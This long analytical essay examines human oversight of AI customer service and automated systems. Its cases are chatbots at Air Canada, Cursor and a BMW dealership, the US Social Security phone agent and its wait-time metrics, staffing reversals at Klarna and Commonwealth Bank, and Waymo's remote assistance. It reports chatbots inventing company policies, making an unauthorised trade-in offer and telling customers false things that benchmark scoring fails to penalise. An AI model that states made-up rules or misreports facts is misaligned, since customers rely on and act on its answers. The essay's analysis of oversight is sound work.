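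Checking statements is harder than checking actions. Aesthetify's filter is dependable, but it would also stop the chatbot from naming a colleague who really is a specialist. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a compromise that turns a written policy into a program made of narrow yes-or-no questions. A language model answers the questions, and ordinary code combines the answers. For a rule on handoffs, the model judges separately whether the conversation warranted a human and whether the final reply connected the customer to one. The reply passes only if the two answers match. Giving only a phone number or a link to a help centre does not count as a connection. Staff can inspect the logic, but the model may still answer a question wrongly.

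Restricting what a chatbot may offer or change limits the cost of its mistakes. In 2026 "Quinn", the chatbot at the dealership BMW Toronto, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his used car, exactly what he still owed on it. The dealership said the chatbot had confused the two sums, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). An employee noticed and withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that the dealership now leaves such deals to humans. A cap could achieve much the same with less staff time. The chatbot would make small offers itself and send larger ones to an employee before the customer saw them.

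Account changes need similar limits. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) examines when an AI agent should proceed, when it should ask the customer a question, and when it should reason longer about a change it cannot undo. For a change such as a new email address, a fixed check that the request comes from the account's owner is safer than the agent's judgment, however long it reasons.

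Somebody also has to read the transcripts. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) recommends spot checks, along with topic filters, monitoring and escalation to human review. But random spot checks often miss rare errors. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an invented rule, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including one. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance. They can improve their chances by also searching for conversations in which the chatbot cites a policy, promises money or calls a fault intentional.

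Once a company knows of one wrong answer, it can use the same kind of search to find other customers who received it. The tribunal's decision does not mention any attempt by Air Canada to look for them.

### When to hand over to a person

Some laws give customers a right to a human agent, but a company must also decide when its chatbot should hand over without being asked. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) collects the usual advice: the chatbot should start the handoff before a frustrated customer demands it, tell the customer why, and give the employee a readable summary of the conversation and of everything it has tried. The paper also rejects the common view that a high handoff rate means the AI has failed. Managers can easily take that view if they watch the containment rate, which is the share of conversations the chatbot handles without an employee.

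According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce already pass the conversation history to the employee, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary. Receiving this information doesn't mean the employee has understood the case. If a chatbot has invented a rule, its summary might present the rule as fact, and a busy employee might repeat it.

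A field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), provides evidence on timing. An AI agent handled chats, and human workers could take over. The results depended on why they did so:

| Reason for the takeover | Result |
|---|---|
| The inquiry was beyond the AI's abilities | Customer ratings and repeat attempts were about the same as in chats that humans handled throughout, but the chats took longer |
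| An algorithm detected frustration or scepticism | Chats were longer and service quality was worse, both in the customers' view and on objective measures |
| A worker chose to step in before the algorithm raised an alert | Workers resolved problems effectively and partly reversed the customers' bad mood |

This favours early handoffs, but the three groups are not strictly comparable. The researchers could not randomly assign frustration, and customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems from the start. Workers may also have chosen chats they thought they could rescue. A cleaner test would randomly vary how much frustration the algorithm must detect before it hands the chat to a person.

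An algorithm that detects frustration would have missed Moffatt, who had no reason to be annoyed by an answer that seemed helpful. Catching that kind of error requires a trigger other than the customer's mood. The chatbot could hand the conversation to a person whenever it finds no approved passage to support its answer, or whenever a customer is about to spend money relying on an exception to the normal rules.

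### Testing an agent more than once

Before launch, an operator can test an agent on simulated customers. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used public test of this kind, *τ-bench*. A language model plays a customer with a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written policy, and uses software tools to read and change a database. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 115 tasks, 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change data. The airline part has 50 tasks.

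*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes a task if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain all the required information, which a program checks by matching text. This scoring does not penalise extra false statements. An agent that handled an order correctly and then invented a login policy could still pass, so a high score is only weak evidence that an agent will avoid the kind of error that Air Canada and Cursor had to correct.

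Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their metric, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in every one of *k* attempts. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials scores 3/4 for a single attempt, but only 3/6, or a half, for two attempts in a row.

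Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success at each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result is then 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

Two agents with the same 90 per cent average can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 43 per cent for eight attempts. One that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 90 per cent. The second agent is easier to control because the operator can find the tasks it fails and give them to employees, whereas the first could fail on any task.

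In 2024 leading agents, such as those using OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and they succeeded in all eight attempts at a task in fewer than 25 per cent of retail cases. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the benchmark to study consistency, as in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and they have also extended it. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds technical support for phones. In these tasks the customer also has tools, and the agent must explain how to use them. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telehealth.

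High scores on these tests may be unreliable. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that the original test still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome, and that its method of combining scores overestimates some models. *Lost in Simulation* found that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

An operator would learn more from a private test that uses its own policies and past complaints and deducts marks for false statements. The operator should run each case many times, and repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the policies change. An agent that fails one time in ten will still pass eight runs in a row 43 per cent of the time. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

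### The comparison with human agents

Companies can fairly reply that human agents misstate policy too. There is little public data on how often they do, so human and AI error rates are hard to compare. Some indirect evidence favours AI. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* cites research in which voice-based AI reduced complaints to a call centre, although speech recognition failures increased them. In the Alibaba chats that needed no human, customers gave the AI lower ratings, but the researchers attributed this to its communication style rather than worse solutions. Neither complaints nor ratings measure accuracy well, because a customer who gets a false but welcome answer may be satisfied at the time.

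Even with good data, an average error rate would not show how errors are spread. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about bereavement fares. If human agents independently get the rule wrong 3 per cent of the time, about 30 customers will receive a wrong answer. A chatbot might get only 1 per cent of all questions wrong, but if its source text on bereavement fares is faulty, it could give the wrong answer to all 1,000. A customer who phones human agents twice may get two different answers and realise that something is wrong, whereas the chatbot would repeat its answer, which the customer might take as confirmation.

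Human agents can also share an error, for instance when they all use the same bad script. A chatbot is easier to correct, because one fix applies to every later conversation, while a company with hundreds of agents has to retrain them. But the fix doesn't help customers the chatbot has already misled. Air Canada noted the fault within three days of seeing Moffatt's screenshot, but Moffatt became entitled to the $812.02 only after another year and an order from the tribunal.

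## The US Social Security phone line: an AI agent between callers and staff

Moffatt could phone Air Canada and speak to an employee the same day. People have often found it harder to reach staff by phone at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits. In August the SSA (2026) said it would pay 75 million people more than $1.6 trillion this year. More than a third of recipients in one survey said they couldn't afford necessities such as food or housing without their benefits, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*.

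The agency's national 800 number received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Nobody decides benefit claims on this line, but many people call it when a payment stops. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, describes the case of Dolores Taylor, who is 84 and lives in a remote Alaskan town. She needed to give the agency her new bank details after it paused her payments. She phoned repeatedly without reaching an employee and asked for a callback that, she says, never came. The nearest suitable office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office eventually resolved the problem.

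### The launch of the phone agent

The SSA introduced an AI agent on the 800 number in April 2025. Former officials told KFF Health News that staff had tested a similar product under President Biden and decided it was not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer at the time, said they had wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first, so that its answers would be accurate and consistent. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, said a former executive had told her that the SSA launched the agent with standard answers to common questions and was watching how it performed. The SSA did not respond to KFF's questions.

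These critics no longer work at the agency, but a report by its own Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), similarly describes a conversational chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. AARP calls it generative AI. Both descriptions could be right if a language model interprets the question and then picks a prepared answer. An agent like that is unlikely to invent a rule the way Cursor's did, but it can do little for a caller whose question is not among the 74.

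### What happens to a call

The AI agent's prompt is "How can I help you today?" At any hour, callers can check a claim, order a replacement Medicare card or request certain forms without speaking to an employee. They can ask for an employee on weekdays between 8 am and 7 pm, and AARP advises saying "agent" to try to bypass the AI. If the expected wait is over five minutes, callers can stay on hold or accept a callback that keeps their place in the queue.

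Callers can fail to reach an employee at several points. When the queues are full, a recorded message tells people to call later and the line disconnects. The system tries a callback three times. The SSA cancels any callback that employees have not got to by the end of the day, so the caller has to start again.

By the auditors' count, automation handled 37 per cent of the year's calls and employees handled 35 per cent. Callers abandoned another 25 per cent, and 3 per cent got a busy message.

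The 37 per cent figure is a poor measure of what the AI agent did. Until April 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about two things counted twice. According to a table from the SSA, about 24.7 million of the year's 34.7 million automated calls came in the seven months to April, most of them before the agent existed. The monthly average was 3.5 million in that period and about 2 million after the SSA corrected its counting.

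The agency also said in July 2025 that the bot handled nearly 41 per cent of calls. Figures that the agency's commissioner, Bisignano (2025), sent to Senator Elizabeth Warren suggest that this percentage leaves out calls the agency did not count as served. From May to August, automation accounted for 41 per cent of callers served, but only 30 per cent of all calls received.

### Callers the agent did not help

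John McGing, a former SSA employee, phoned on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The agent kept giving him standard answers to other questions, and pressing keys had no effect. He told KFF Health News that he reached an employee only after the bot "glitched or whatever".

AARP made about 25 test calls, which it does not present as a scientific sample. On some calls, the agent could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a safety-net benefit with different rules. When the tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the agent recommended the agency's website in general terms. When asked again, it pointed to an online application and added a rule about when to apply.

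Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, described a client who wanted to know whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The AI agent told the client about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. It has also disconnected callers after wrongly treating their questions as answered. Dama says the agent has improved dramatically since its launch. But many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask.

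### Why an hour on hold became 13 minutes

In the summer of 2025, the SSA removed most waiting times from its public website and relied more on a measure called *average speed of answer*. Bisignano told members of Congress that the wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. Warren asked the inspector general to check the agency's figures.

According to the auditors, the counted wait starts when a caller asks for an employee and ends when an employee answers or the caller accepts a callback. Callers who accept the first offer of a callback are counted as waiting zero minutes, however long the callback takes. Callers who give up or get a busy message are not counted.

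Suppose ten people ask for an employee. Two stay on hold for 65 minutes each, and eight immediately accept a callback, which comes 115 minutes later. The average speed of answer is (2 × 65 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 13 minutes, although nobody spoke to an employee in under an hour. More generally, if a share *c* of callers accept a callback at once and the rest hold for *h* minutes on average, the measure is

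(1 − *c*)*h*.

The time to a callback, *b*, does not appear. Including it gives an average wait of

(1 − *c*)*h* + *cb* = 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 115 = 105 minutes.

This example uses the agency's own figures for June 2025, rounded. The official average speed of answer that month was 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited an average of 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*.

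Under this rule, the average also improves whenever more people choose callbacks, even if nobody gets through any sooner. This happened on a large scale between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The first four rows below come from Bisignano's letter, and the last applies the second formula to them.

| | Oct 2023 to Aug 2024 | Oct 2024 to Aug 2025 | August 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls handled by callback | 31% | 73% | 62% |
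| Average time on hold | 41 min | 57 min | 22 min |
| Average time to a callback | 71 min | 113 min | 64 min |
| **Average speed of answer** | **29 min** | **16 min** | **9 min** |
| Average wait, callbacks included | about 50 min | about 98 min | about 48 min |

Over the eleven months, callers waited longer than the year before, both on hold and for callbacks, yet the official figure improved by almost half. By August 2025 actual waits had fallen, but the average including callbacks was still more than five times the official figure. The auditors did not check the 2024 data, which came from an older phone system.

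There is a reasonable case for treating callbacks differently, because people can get on with their day while they wait for one. But the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Delivers Faster Service to More People* (2025) described the measure as the average wait "for those who need an agent", and put it at 8 minutes in July 2025. The agency's own figures for that month were 21 minutes on hold and an hour for a callback.

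The two sides also disagree about whether the agency changed the formula. Government Executive (2026) reports that Bisignano began counting callbacks as zero in summer 2025. An agency spokesperson told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that the figures followed a "long-held measurement methodology". The table supports the agency, unless the agency recalculated the older figures. For 2024, 69 per cent of 41 minutes is about 28 minutes, close to the 29 the agency reported. The agency more clearly changed which figures it published.

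The auditors concluded that the published figures were accurate and that phone service had improved. Their report gives separate times for holds and callbacks, but no combined figure. An unpublished draft included one, called "total wait time", which averaged from 46 minutes to over two hours during 2025. The figure disappeared after the agency reviewed the draft, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Social Security News' *You Can’t Trust Social Security’s IG* (2026). The second formula roughly reproduces it from the published report, giving about 46 minutes for September and two and a quarter hours for January.

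Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff ran their own test of the line in June 2025 by calling and waiting on hold. According to the log her office published, employees answered 19 of the 51 calls, after an average wait of 102 minutes. The line dropped 23 calls, and the staff gave up on the other nine. No call made at 2 pm or later reached an employee. The test covered six days and spread calls evenly across the day, which may be why its average is much higher than the official 64.5 minutes.

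### What containment rates leave out

The SSA's count of calls handled by automation is close to a containment rate, because it covers callers who used the automated service and never reached an employee. It is better than a count that includes everyone who hung up on the agent, because the SSA separately recorded 3.8 million calls between May and September 2025 in which callers hung up before giving a response or completing a task. But a caller who hears an irrelevant answer and then gives up would apparently still count as served.

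Imagine that 100 people call a phone agent. It solves the problems of 40, 10 give up and 50 reach an employee, so the containment rate is 50 per cent. The operator then changes the agent to ignore the first two requests for a human. It still solves 40 problems, but 25 people give up and 35 reach an employee. Containment rises to 65 per cent, although the agent helps no more people than before. The queue for employees is also shorter, so the average speed of answer probably improves too. If the 15 extra people who gave up call again the next day, the agent handles more calls, which a manager could mistake for rising demand.

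To see the difference, an operator can track people whose calls ended with the agent and count how many phone again or visit an office about the same problem within a week or so. People who got what they needed have little reason to do either. This count misses people who give up for good, so the operator also has to check a sample of cases later. It can look up whether a change of address went through, or phone people after a few days to ask whether their problem was solved.

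The SSA offers a post-call survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. Of those who answered it in fiscal year 2025, 87 per cent said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. People who dealt only with the automated system can leave feedback on the agency's website, but those who have just given up on a bot are unlikely to do so. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls, which can show that an answer was wrong but not always whether the caller later got the right one.

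Abandonment figures are more useful if they include what the caller asked for, because a caller who hangs up after hearing that a claim is in progress may have been helped, while one who hangs up after saying "agent" three times has not. The most direct measure of access to a human would be the share of callers who asked for one and spoke to one the same day, along with the median and longest waits. The SSA told the auditors that it had no median wait time.

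Callers who reach an employee may still not get their issue resolved. In May 2026 the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR surveyed 187 lawyers and other advocates who deal with the agency. In their report, *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), more than 70 per cent said they typically could not resolve a client's issue within two contacts. One advocate in Vermont wrote that waits may be falling but "callers are not getting help once they get through". Advocates see harder cases than most callers have, and many of their complaints concerned calls to local offices that the agency had rerouted elsewhere.

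### Better technology or borrowed staff

The Social Security Administration treats the audit as a vindication. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), it said it had served 65 per cent more callers than the year before and credited technology, self-service and better processes. The old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before people began to get busy messages, while some queues on the new one can hold 40,000. However, the 65 per cent increase includes automated calls from the months when the agency was counting responses.

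The monthly figures suggest that extra staff contributed more than the AI agent to the sharpest drop in hold times. The number of employees available for the 800 number fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local field offices to the phones each day. Between June and July, average time on hold fell from 65 minutes to 21. The AI agent had been running since April. Daily calls also fell by about an eighth, so the extra staff were probably not the only cause.

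Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought back support staff after replacing them with AI, but the SSA moved staff to its phones from elsewhere in the agency, and critics say their previous work has suffered. Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, calculate that the agency lost about 7,500 employees, or 13 per cent, between January 2025 and January 2026. They say it moved another 500 field office staff to the phones in December and 800 from claims processing in January, often with only a few hours' training. Callers may therefore get through faster but wait longer for their claims, because staff who would have processed them are answering phones.

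Bisignano has defended himself by saying he is "putting people where the work is", according to Rep. Larson's office. Managers told the auditors that they had been monitoring the field offices and had found no major problems, but the auditors did not check this.

### Waiting times in 2026

The official average speed of answer kept falling, from 11 minutes in January 2026 to under 5 in May and 0.6 in July. For the whole fiscal year it was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Bisignano has compared the May figure with the November 2023 peak of 42 minutes, but the average had already fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024.

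Other figures are better evidence of progress because they do not depend on how the agency times callbacks. Between October 2025 and April 2026, 75 per cent of callers who wanted an employee reached one, compared with 48 per cent a year earlier. Employees served 22.9 million callers on the 800 number, up from 17.5 million.

At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks still count as zero wait time and said they generally come in under 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. The last audited average wait for a callback, for September 2025, was 62 minutes. Without a current average for callbacks, July's figure of 0.6 minutes is hard to interpret. Employees may have answered nearly everyone within a minute, or 2 per cent of callers may have held for half an hour while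 the rest waited for callbacks.

The agency has meanwhile extended automated self-service to callers to every field office. From October 2025 to April 2026, it counted 5.7 million field office callers as served this way, up from 1.4 million a year earlier, while the number served by employees fell from 15.3 million to 11.8 million. Employees served more callers on the 800 number, but the drop at field offices offset about two-thirds of that increase.

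## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: replacing support staff and bringing them back

The Social Security Administration could shorten its phone queues because it still had field office staff to reassign. Handing cases from an AI system to people works only if the operator has kept enough trained staff to take them, so cutting support staff may also cost the operator some control over the system. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, both cut back on human support as they automated, and both admitted in 2025 that they had made mistakes. Both have since automated more of their customer support, although people often cite them as proof that AI customer support failed.

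### Klarna's claims for its assistant

In February 2024 Klarna launched a support assistant built on OpenAI's technology. A month later, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

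These figures all come from the company and are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for roughly 2,600 full-time employees, not 700. Human agents can handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include time that customers spent waiting, so the figures could all be true. In that case, the drop from 11 minutes to 2 is a poor measure of how much work the assistant saved. The satisfaction scores are also hard to compare, because the assistant probably dealt with the easier two-thirds of chats.

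Klarna's accounts provide a partial check. The newsletter Fintech Takes found in the company's stock market filing that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million the year it launched. The decline might have stalled without the assistant, but these totals don't show how much of the 2024 fall was due to it rather than to whatever had cut costs the year before.

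### Klarna's change of course

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which agents log in and work remotely. It hoped these remote workers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

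Klarna had therefore never stopped using people, but it was not returning to its old staffing either. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents, and was "very much still AI-first". March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks too.

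In September Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs, referring to other areas as well as customer service. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) counted over two dozen vacancies on the company's website. The year before, he had said that the workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800.

Meanwhile the assistant took on more work. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). A year later Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that also handles returns (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

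The company's spending fits this mixture of more AI and some extra human support. Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) reports customer service and operations costs of $112 million for the first half of 2026, up from $102 million a year earlier. After earlier falls, these costs rose by 10 per cent, while revenue rose by 35 per cent, or 27 per cent excluding gains from selling loans. The accounts do not show how much was spent on human agents.

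According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, the assistant is available around the clock in more than 25 markets, and customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if it cannot resolve their issue. This is slightly narrower than Siemiatkowski's promise, since a customer may have to try the assistant first. Some agents have the authority to write off a vulnerable customer's debt. Specialist teams handle complex complaints, and Klarna analyses the causes each month to find systemic problems.

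### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line. The bot identifies what callers want and passes them to a specialist if necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported.

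Even if that number was right, it did not obviously justify 45 redundancies. It works out at about 44 calls a week for each employee, or nine per working day. Unless the calls lasted most of an hour, far fewer people could have handled them. The employees may have had other duties, and the bank may have had reasons it didn't publish. The contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*), so the reduction was less than 1 per cent, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation between weeks.

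The Finance Sector Union challenged the figure. According to its *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the bank gave no evidence for the reduction, would not explain how it had chosen the 45 roles, and was hiring for similar roles in India. Union members said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

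In August the bank withdrew the redundancies. It told Digital Nation that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank or leave. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, management admitted that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

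Because Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, it could keep experienced staff. If it had discovered the mistake a year later, it would have had to recruit and train new people while callers waited.

### What stayed automated

The bank kept the jobs after the reversal but continued to automate. In July 2026 it announced a new platform, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million conversations a month by phone and message. Bots answer simple questions, while regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow a fixed process. If the system detects language that suggests a customer is vulnerable, it transfers the conversation and its context to a specialist, but this does not protect customers whose vulnerability it fails to detect.

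The bank says 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. Like a containment rate, this figure may include customers who gave up.

Commonwealth Bank has continued to cut jobs. Henderson (2026) reports in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* that the latest round follows about 300 earlier cuts, but that only six of the new cuts are directly due to automation. The bank is also spending A$90 million over three years on a programme that helps employees build skills and find other roles at the bank (Commonwealth Bank, 2026).

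These cases don't settle whether AI can handle routine support well. The favourable figures come from the companies, and there is no independent measure of how many customers got the right answer. Bringing staff back doesn't show that AI was incapable of the work, since Siemiatkowski blamed an excessive focus on cost and the bank admitted misjudging how many people it still needed.

There is little systematic evidence about other firms. ITPro described Commonwealth Bank as one of many companies scrapping plans for automated support teams, but a list of reversals cannot show how common they are, because companies that rehire staff are more likely to make the news than those that carry on without them.

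Some firms use AI mainly to help their existing staff. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to give a customer a discount code. Now the adviser types a request. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that AI tools have cut the time spent on each case by 64 per cent. The company could use the time it saves to shorten customers' waits or to employ fewer advisers.

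### How many people an operator needs to keep

An operator can easily overestimate how much work a bot removes, because the contacts that remain are harder. Suppose a company receives 1,000 contacts a day. Of these, 700 are simple and take an employee 4 minutes each, and 300 are difficult and take 20 minutes each, for a total of 8,800 minutes. A bot that resolves every simple contact removes 70 per cent of the contacts but only 2,800 minutes, or 32 per cent of the work. If the company then cuts its staff by 70 per cent, it has 2,640 minutes of staff time left for 6,000 minutes of difficult contacts.

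A small human team can also be overwhelmed when the bot gets worse. The more a company relies on its bot, the smaller the failure needed to do this. If a bot resolves 84.6 per cent of contacts and a faulty update reduces that to 69.2 per cent, the share that people have to handle doubles from 15.4 to 30.8 per cent. For a bot that resolves 95 per cent, a drop to 90 per cent is enough to double the staff's share.

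If the bot that resolves 84.6 per cent of contacts were switched off, employees would have to handle about six and a half times as many as they do now. Freelancers who can log in at short notice, as in Klarna's trial, or employees from other departments could serve as a reserve. Either group would need regular practice and permission to correct mistakes.

### Who pays for a failed contact

Companies automate support to save money on each contact, but customers bear much of the cost when it fails. Suppose an employee costs $6 per contact and a bot costs 50 cents. The bot handles 1,000 contacts and fails in 100 of them. Sixty of those customers persist until they reach an employee, which costs the company another $360. The other 40 give up and lose $200 each. The company saves $5,140 ($6,000 − $500 − $360), and the customers who gave up lose $8,000. If all 100 had given up, the company would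 have saved $5,500. When a customer gives up on recovering a mistaken charge, the company also keeps that money.

Customers can make failures costly for the company by leaving. Let *h* be the cost of a human contact, *a* the cost of an automated one and *f* the share of automated contacts that fail. Of the customers whose contact fails, a share *r* return to an employee and a share *d* take their business elsewhere. If each customer who leaves would have brought in a profit of *V*, the company's saving per contact is

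*h* − *a* − *f*(*rh* + *dV*).

The formula does not include the customer's own loss, so that loss affects the company only if it makes the customer more likely to leave. If *V* is $300 in the example, automation stops saving money once about 17 of the 100 customers leave. The company loses 86 cents per contact if 20 leave and saves $4.54 if two leave.

Competition therefore works best when customers notice bad service and can switch easily. A shopper who is unhappy with Klarna can pay by card next time or use a rival such as Affirm. This gives Klarna a commercial reason to offer human support, and Siemiatkowski described access to a human as important for the brand.

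It works less well for customers who cannot leave. Someone disputing an existing debt to Klarna cannot take the dispute to Affirm. The plasterer could not move his money while his bank had frozen it, and people who receive US Social Security benefits cannot switch to a competing agency.

Competition also gives companies little reason to handle serious problems well when those problems are rare. If one in 1,000 conversations in the Klarna assistant's first month had concerned a serious problem, the assistant could have failed in all 2,300 of them and its average satisfaction score would hardly have changed. Most people choose a bank or payment service without knowing how it treats fraud victims, so a company that pays for experienced staff to help them may attract few extra customers. Some legislators have responded by requiring companies to provide human support.

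At Commonwealth Bank the pressure came from employees, who could see that the lines were busy. Their union was trying to save jobs, but callers also benefited from having more people answering the phones. A company that outsources its support may not get this warning, because the people who see the queues work for a contractor that could lose the business if it complains.

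## Waymo: remote staff and driverless cars in unusual conditions

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. When too few remote staff are on duty, its cars may wait in the middle of a junction and hold up the traffic behind them. By Waymo's own count, its cars crash much less often than human drivers. But a power cut in 2025 and a series of freeway incidents in 2026 showed how much harder the cars are to control in unusual conditions.

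### How Waymo helps a stuck car

The car's software drives. When it cannot settle on a safe course, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene and replies. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the reply is advice, which the software can use or reject. Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they have less control than a human on the loop, who can step in without being asked.

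In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The 70 include an Event Response Team, based entirely in the US, which handles crashes and works with the emergency services. Only this team can move a stopped car remotely, and only at 2 miles an hour, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. Waymo says that its software resolves most of the cars' requests for help before a human responds.

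If remote help fails, Waymo sends a roadside crew or a tow truck. Police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers can also phone a dedicated hotline to ask the company to move a car.

Other companies have similar arrangements. Senator Edward Markey questioned Waymo and six of these companies and found that staff qualifications, response times and the use of overseas workers varied widely, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). He argues that remote assistance needs stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver. Remote staff can also make mistakes. TechYes (2026) mentions a handful of safety incidents related to remote agents, including one in Austin in which a Waymo drove past a school bus.

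### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

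This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and they sent requests faster than agents could answer them. Cars that needed confirmation stayed where they were until an agent responded, so for those cars the agent had become what Baum and Laux call a gate.

Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators, that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the worst of the power cut. One car could have stopped several times, although news reports and city officials often describe the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, about 60, someone had to retrieve the car, which is consistent with the 62 retrievals Waymo later reported.

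The 96 per cent figure has the same weakness as a containment rate. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on would count as a success, regardless of how this affected the people behind it.

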